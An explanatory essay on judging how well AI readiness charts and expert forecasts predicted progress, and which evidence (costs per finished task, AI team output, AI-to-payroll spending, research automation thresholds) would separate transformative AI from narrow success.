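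ChatGPT didn't reach the levels in order, either. Level 2 assistants could take spoken commands, play music and control devices in the home. ChatGPT could do none of these things at launch, though it was far better at conversation. Under the nesting rule, it had not completed level 2, so a strict reader of the chart would have dismissed the product that changed the field.

### How well the charts forecast readiness

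Assistants became general first, although the rule that flat curves are more promising than steep ones implies that self-driving cars should have. Conversation on any topic was widely available within two years of the first edition, but six years after that edition Waymo's cars still work only in particular service areas.

The rule did better with language models. The 2022 edition lists their curve among the flat, promising ones, and they did improve quickly. But it forecast progress on reasoning and common sense only in the longer term. Four years later, according to thezvi, Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster in 2022 could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about conversational AI from two charts in the same publication.

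Both editions warned that the top level for assistants might be changing quickly, because of heavy investment and the popularity of existing assistants. It did change quickly, but mostly not in the way they expected. The breakthrough came when OpenAI, which had no voice assistant like Siri or Alexa, trained a model on huge amounts of text.

The charts don't show this route because each one follows a single technology. In 2020, the top levels for assistants, expert systems and learning from demonstrations all depended on broad knowledge and common sense. Language models supplied much of both for all three technologies at once. A forecaster who studied the charts one at a time saw three obstacles that each seemed to need its own breakthrough.

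This also limits the test. Six technologies is a small sample, and the errors about assistants, translation and learning from demonstrations are closer to one error than three. That isn't enough to show that the method usually fails, but it does suggest that forecasters should ask which missing ability holds back several technologies, because progress on that ability could raise many ratings at once.

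The cautious rating of self-driving cars was more successful. In 2020, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues noted that carmakers and the media had promised that everyone would be a permanent back-seat driver by that year. They took the failure of these promises as a sign of how hard driving is to automate, and rated a car that never needs human attention at TRL 1 to 3. Over the following six years, their rating proved more accurate than the promises.

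### Whether large change followed

None of the four technologies named in the forecast was both general and mature in 2020, so even if they haven't transformed society, that doesn't disprove the claim that general and mature AI signals large change soon. Driverless cars are consistent with the weaker claim that a technology must be both general and mature to cause large change. They are proven in some cities but not yet general, and their effects are still local.

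Scoring speech, text and facial recognition fairly would require before-and-after comparisons, such as how many typists hospitals employ or how often police arrest the wrong person after a false match. Counting products or installed cameras isn't enough, because an installed system may change very little. Without before-and-after comparisons, these three technologies are not evidence for or against the claim.

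Machine translation is the closest to a counterexample. By 2020, people could translate text on almost any subject for free, and the technology was proven in everyday use. But according to both editions, it could not really replace qualified translators when a text was complex or the business important. It helped most when readers only needed the general meaning, as with a social media post. A technology can be broad and reliable enough to sell but still not good enough to replace the people who do the work. The two scales don't measure that difference in quality separately, though it may determine how large the effects are.

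Assistants provide the best test of the forecast because they have since become both general and mature. Whether the forecast came true depends on what "massive" change means, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues set no measurable threshold. If use by a billion people is enough, massive change arrived within a few years, but there isn't yet evidence for the stricter standard of practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life. US productivity growth is still close to its recent average, and the clearest effect on jobs is a drop in hiring of young people in a few occupations.

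It's too early to count this as a failure of the claim. Only four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, and factories took about a decade to benefit once electricity was cheap and suited to their machines. It's also unclear when to start counting, because AI could converse on any topic by 2023, but when Epoch AI tested models in autumn 2026, none produced work that met its standard for employees. If the large effects depend on meeting that standard, the period in which they should appear has hardly begun.

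## Which evidence separates transformative power from narrow success

Governments and firms that have to prepare for large change can't wait until that period is over, so they have to judge from what they can observe now, much of which is ambiguous. An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true. For example, a wet pavement usually suggests rain, but not on a street that the council washes every morning, because the pavement would be wet either way.

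### How far one observation should change a forecast

This example uses invented numbers to compare two hypotheses about the next ten years. Under "transformation", AI brings practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life. Under "narrow success", AI keeps breaking records and changes a few fields, but most of life goes on much as before. A planner starts by giving transformation a probability of 30%.

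| Observation | Likelihood under transformation | Likelihood under narrow success | Planner's new probability of transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record exam score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 31% |
| Firms rebuild their work around AI | 0.60 | 0.10 | 72% |

The second result comes from:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

The exam score hardly matters because the planner expected it either way. Ten such scores would raise the probability to 42% if they were independent, but models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so the actual increase would be smaller.

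If models stopped setting benchmark records, the planner's probability of a coming transformation would fall from 30% to 18%, a larger change than a new record would cause. Benchmarks are therefore more useful for casting doubt on a transformation than for confirming one.

The result also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the rival is a transformation that takes forty years, some firms would still start rebuilding early, so the likelihood might be 0.30 instead of 0.10, and the planner would end up at 46% instead of 72%. Rebuilding is good evidence that AI's effects won't stay narrow, but weaker evidence that they will come soon. Buying AI alone doesn't count as rebuilding. Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the old shafts had adopted electricity without rebuilding anything.

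The same rule applies to news. After METR published a report from inside Anthropic, several forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks what they had expected METR to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Anyone who believed the companies should have changed their forecast little. But METR is an outside organisation, so its report was evidence for anyone who had distrusted the companies.

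### Milestones that unlock others

The earliest signs that researchers have proposed are technical. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) looks for abilities that would make many others possible, and calls them canaries after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Experts first list what current methods can't do. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of their tools, and psychologists name human abilities that machines lack. Starting from these limits means the experts don't have to guess the whole route to human-level AI. They then draw a map of milestones, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any that must be reached before something important can be.

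As a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts to map the way to AI that matches an average adult at economically useful thinking. The map produced three candidates:

- flexible memory, which lets a system store knowledge, reuse it and revise it
- the ability to represent an input as separate abstract parts, which they expected to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning about things that aren't visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions.

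They drew the arrows themselves, so the candidates only illustrate the method. Later events show how hard the method would be to use. Models now prove famous theorems, but no agreed test showed beforehand that they had acquired the abstract representations that mathematics was supposed to need. Either models acquired those representations without anyone noticing, or they learned to do mathematics another way. Memory looks like a better candidate, since it seems to explain most of the gap between models' standard and adapted scores on ARC-AGI-3.

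A wrong map could draw attention to the wrong research. The method also assumes some delay between a milestone and whatever it unlocks, so even a correct map might give little warning if that delay is short. Cremer and Whittlestone also worry that mapping the obstacles could help developers overcome them sooner.

AI researchers tend to name signs that are easier to check. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentioned coding ability most often when discussing what would change their minds. One gave the example of a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Another would look for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Two mentioned companies keeping their best models for their own research, which would also hide the other signs from outsiders.

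The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests two thresholds at which planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off. The first is AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and the second is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Both thresholds may be close. METR's latest results show a 50% time horizon of about a working week, which would reach four weeks by mid-2027 at the recent growth rate. Anthropic's figure for research done with only high-level supervision was 26% in August. Neither measure matches its threshold exactly, because a 50% success rate is too low to rely on and Anthropic chose its own definition.

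Progress on real work may also be slower than the test results suggest. Naam finds that between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. If that continues, a threshold based on test tasks will trigger too early.

### What a finished task costs

A firm has reason to use AI for a task once the AI is good enough and costs less than a person. Cost should therefore fall before adoption rises. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it cost to run language models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score in science questions or mathematics fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. In programming, the data cover so few models that they are consistent with no fall at all.

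Meanwhile, the price of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

A benchmark record shows that a task has become possible, and the price trend helps us estimate when it might become routine. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one of its early ARC-AGI results. If the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year, the same result would cost $30 to $120 per task two years later.

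But these are prices for benchmark answers, and a firm also pays for failed attempts and for checking. If it keeps trying until an attempt passes the check, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then:

cost per finished task = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose an AI's attempt at a task costs $20, checking it costs $30 and half of the attempts succeed. A finished task then costs $100, and a person would do it for $80. If the price of an attempt falls tenfold, the cost per finished task falls only to $64, because checking still costs $30. If the price stays the same but the success rate rises to 80%, the cost falls to $62.50. Either change makes the AI cheaper than the person, but a forecaster who watched only the price of an attempt would miss the second.

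Prices can also fall for reasons that won't last. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the decline to competition between suppliers, which can't lower prices much further once profit margins are gone. They had to recover old prices from archived web pages because testing companies publish scores more readily than costs. They recommend that anyone who reports a score also report what it cost.

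### AI teams and the firms built around them

Even cheap and capable AI may change little if it can't work in an organisation. Imas and colleagues separate competence from coordination in their model of the firm. They want benchmarks to measure how output grows as more identical AI copies are added, each with the same computing power.

Suppose one copy of model A produces 10 units of work and one copy of model B produces 5, but a team of ten copies of either model produces 40. An ordinary benchmark, which tests a single copy, would rank A well ahead. Going from one copy to ten multiplies A's output by four and B's by eight. If each further tenfold increase does the same, a hundred copies of A would produce 160 units and a hundred copies of B would produce 320. B is therefore the more likely basis for a large AI firm.

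Imas and colleagues would also keep total computing power the same when comparing successive generations of models. Otherwise a newer model might seem better only because it used more.

The choice of task could easily distort this measure. A thousand agents answering unrelated letters don't need to cooperate, so their output grows in proportion to their number. The test has to use tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as designing a product and writing its manual while the design keeps changing.

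Imas and colleagues would compare firms' spending on AI with their spending on payroll. Unlike the usual adoption surveys, this ratio would separate heavy users from light ones. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, equivalent to a $600,000 salary spread over 250 working days. Few firms are likely to be near that level, so a broad rise in the ratio would be hard to explain as experimentation.

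When AI prices fall, the ratio can miss growth in AI use. If a firm's AI bill stays at $200,000 while the price of a given result falls fivefold, the firm gets five times as much work from AI, but the ratio doesn't change. A rising bill can also mean the firm is wasting money on AI. The ratio is better evidence when combined with output figures. If AI spending rises while the firm needs less payroll for each unit it sells, AI is probably replacing paid work.

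New firms may show the change sooner than old ones. Studies that Imas and colleagues cite found that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other start-ups founded at the same time, with smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers. This pattern could be a fashion among start-ups, many of which will fail. These firms' share of sales in each industry would be better evidence than their number.

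Where the disruption appears also matters. According to Imas and colleagues, it is clearest on online freelance platforms, where jobs and earnings fell after AI tools arrived and the remaining work became more complex. Narrow success would also produce this pattern, since freelancers often work alone. The same pattern among employees who depend on colleagues would be much stronger evidence of transformation. Imas and colleagues recommend looking for it in data that follow workers and their employers over several years.

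### Early signs and late signs

The signs that come first are the hardest to interpret, and the clearest ones may come too late to be of much use.

| Indicator | When it would change | Whether anyone collects it |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones that unlock others | Possibly years before any product | A trial map from 2021 |
| Share of AI research that AI does | Before the resulting models reach customers | Some AI companies, using their own definitions |
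| Cost per finished task | Before firms adopt AI for that task | Benchmark costs in part; costs of real jobs are mostly private |
| Output of AI teams | Before firms reorganise | Early experiments |
| AI spending compared with payroll | As firms reorganise | No public series for the whole economy, as far as is known |
| Sales of firms built around AI | As they displace older firms | Studies of start-ups, mostly of staffing |
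| National productivity | Possibly years after firms reorganise | Government statisticians, every quarter |

The length of the warning depends on how quickly capable AI spreads. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that less than ten will. This is one person's judgement, but both timescales are plausible, and they need very different plans. A government with ten years could wait for data on firms' spending, but if it had only three, national statistics would be almost useless as a warning, because even an extra percentage point of annual productivity growth takes about four years to detect.

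How much evidence a planner should wait for depends on what it costs to act. Suppose a transformation would cost an unprepared country $10 billion, and a plan would prevent the whole loss. A $1 billion plan is worthwhile if the probability of transformation is above 10%, so the planner who starts at 30% should adopt it now. A $6 billion plan is worthwhile only above 60%, and reaching that probability would take evidence about as strong as firms rebuilding around AI.

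Sarma and colleagues also match each kind of action to its own evidence. They would base safety measures on what models can do and whether it makes existing risks worse. Policies for workers can respond to observed job losses and changes in productivity. They warn that annual reviews will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, so they want several imperfect indicators tracked in real time. That makes sense for reversible measures but is riskier for expensive commitments, because tracking more indicators leads to more frequent false alarms.

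Zvi adds that a plan should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. By this standard, waiting for conclusive economic data is a bad plan, and so is committing all resources to a single early date.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts also show what people expected before they saw the evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes an earlier survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

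| Quantity | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Survey of 421 | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cybench, a cybersecurity test | Survey of 421 | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Survey of 421 | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Survey of 421 | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
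| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The survey's benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with errors in both directions, but its revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of that error came from an out-of-date starting figure. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, which is too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

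Forecasters don't always get benchmarks right and revenue wrong. Todd's benchmark forecasts were far too low, while a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. In an earlier tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed, forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and somewhat overestimated economic indicators.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054, according to Todd. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous, in September 2026. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

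The revenue error is some evidence that forecasts of economic effects are also far too low, because it shows that customers found more uses for AI than even enthusiasts expected. But the survey missed by only about $14 billion, or roughly 0.05% of US GDP, so a forecaster could get revenue badly wrong and still be right about growth.

Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is little evidence that they can forecast transformation, because people who expected a fast transformation and people who expected none made the same prediction. Hanania points out in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that those who predicted rapid improvement have been right, but the growth and job losses expected by those who predicted a transformed world have not yet appeared. By the likelihood rule, their absence counts against the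 fastest scenarios but barely against a transformation in the 2030s.

The benchmark results don't settle the dispute either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher scores, but they were no more accurate than the rest. Epoch AI notes that someone can forecast the same scores as an enthusiast and still expect slow change if they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

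In a Forecasting Research Institute survey described in Noahpinion's *Roundup #80*, economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public largely agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2030. Only the AI experts expected much faster economic growth, and even their most optimistic figure was 5.3% a year. Economists cited bottlenecks, slow adoption and shortages of energy and chips.

The survey's moderate scenario for 2030 included coding tasks that take a person five days. METR's results suggest that models can already complete about half of such tasks, four years early. Economists who thought the economic effects would be delayed mainly by the limits of AI should now expect them sooner, but the results should matter much less to those who expect delays from energy, regulation or firms that are slow to reorganise.

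Forecasts are more useful when they concern a measure between test scores and GDP, such as the share of work that involves AI. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected this share to be 4% by the end of 2025, and the estimate was 5.7%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts expect AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. Reaching 18% from 5.7% in mid-2025 would require growth of about 23% a year, but the share rose by 39% between late 2024 and mid-2025. Unless growth has slowed sharply since then, that forecast will also be too low.
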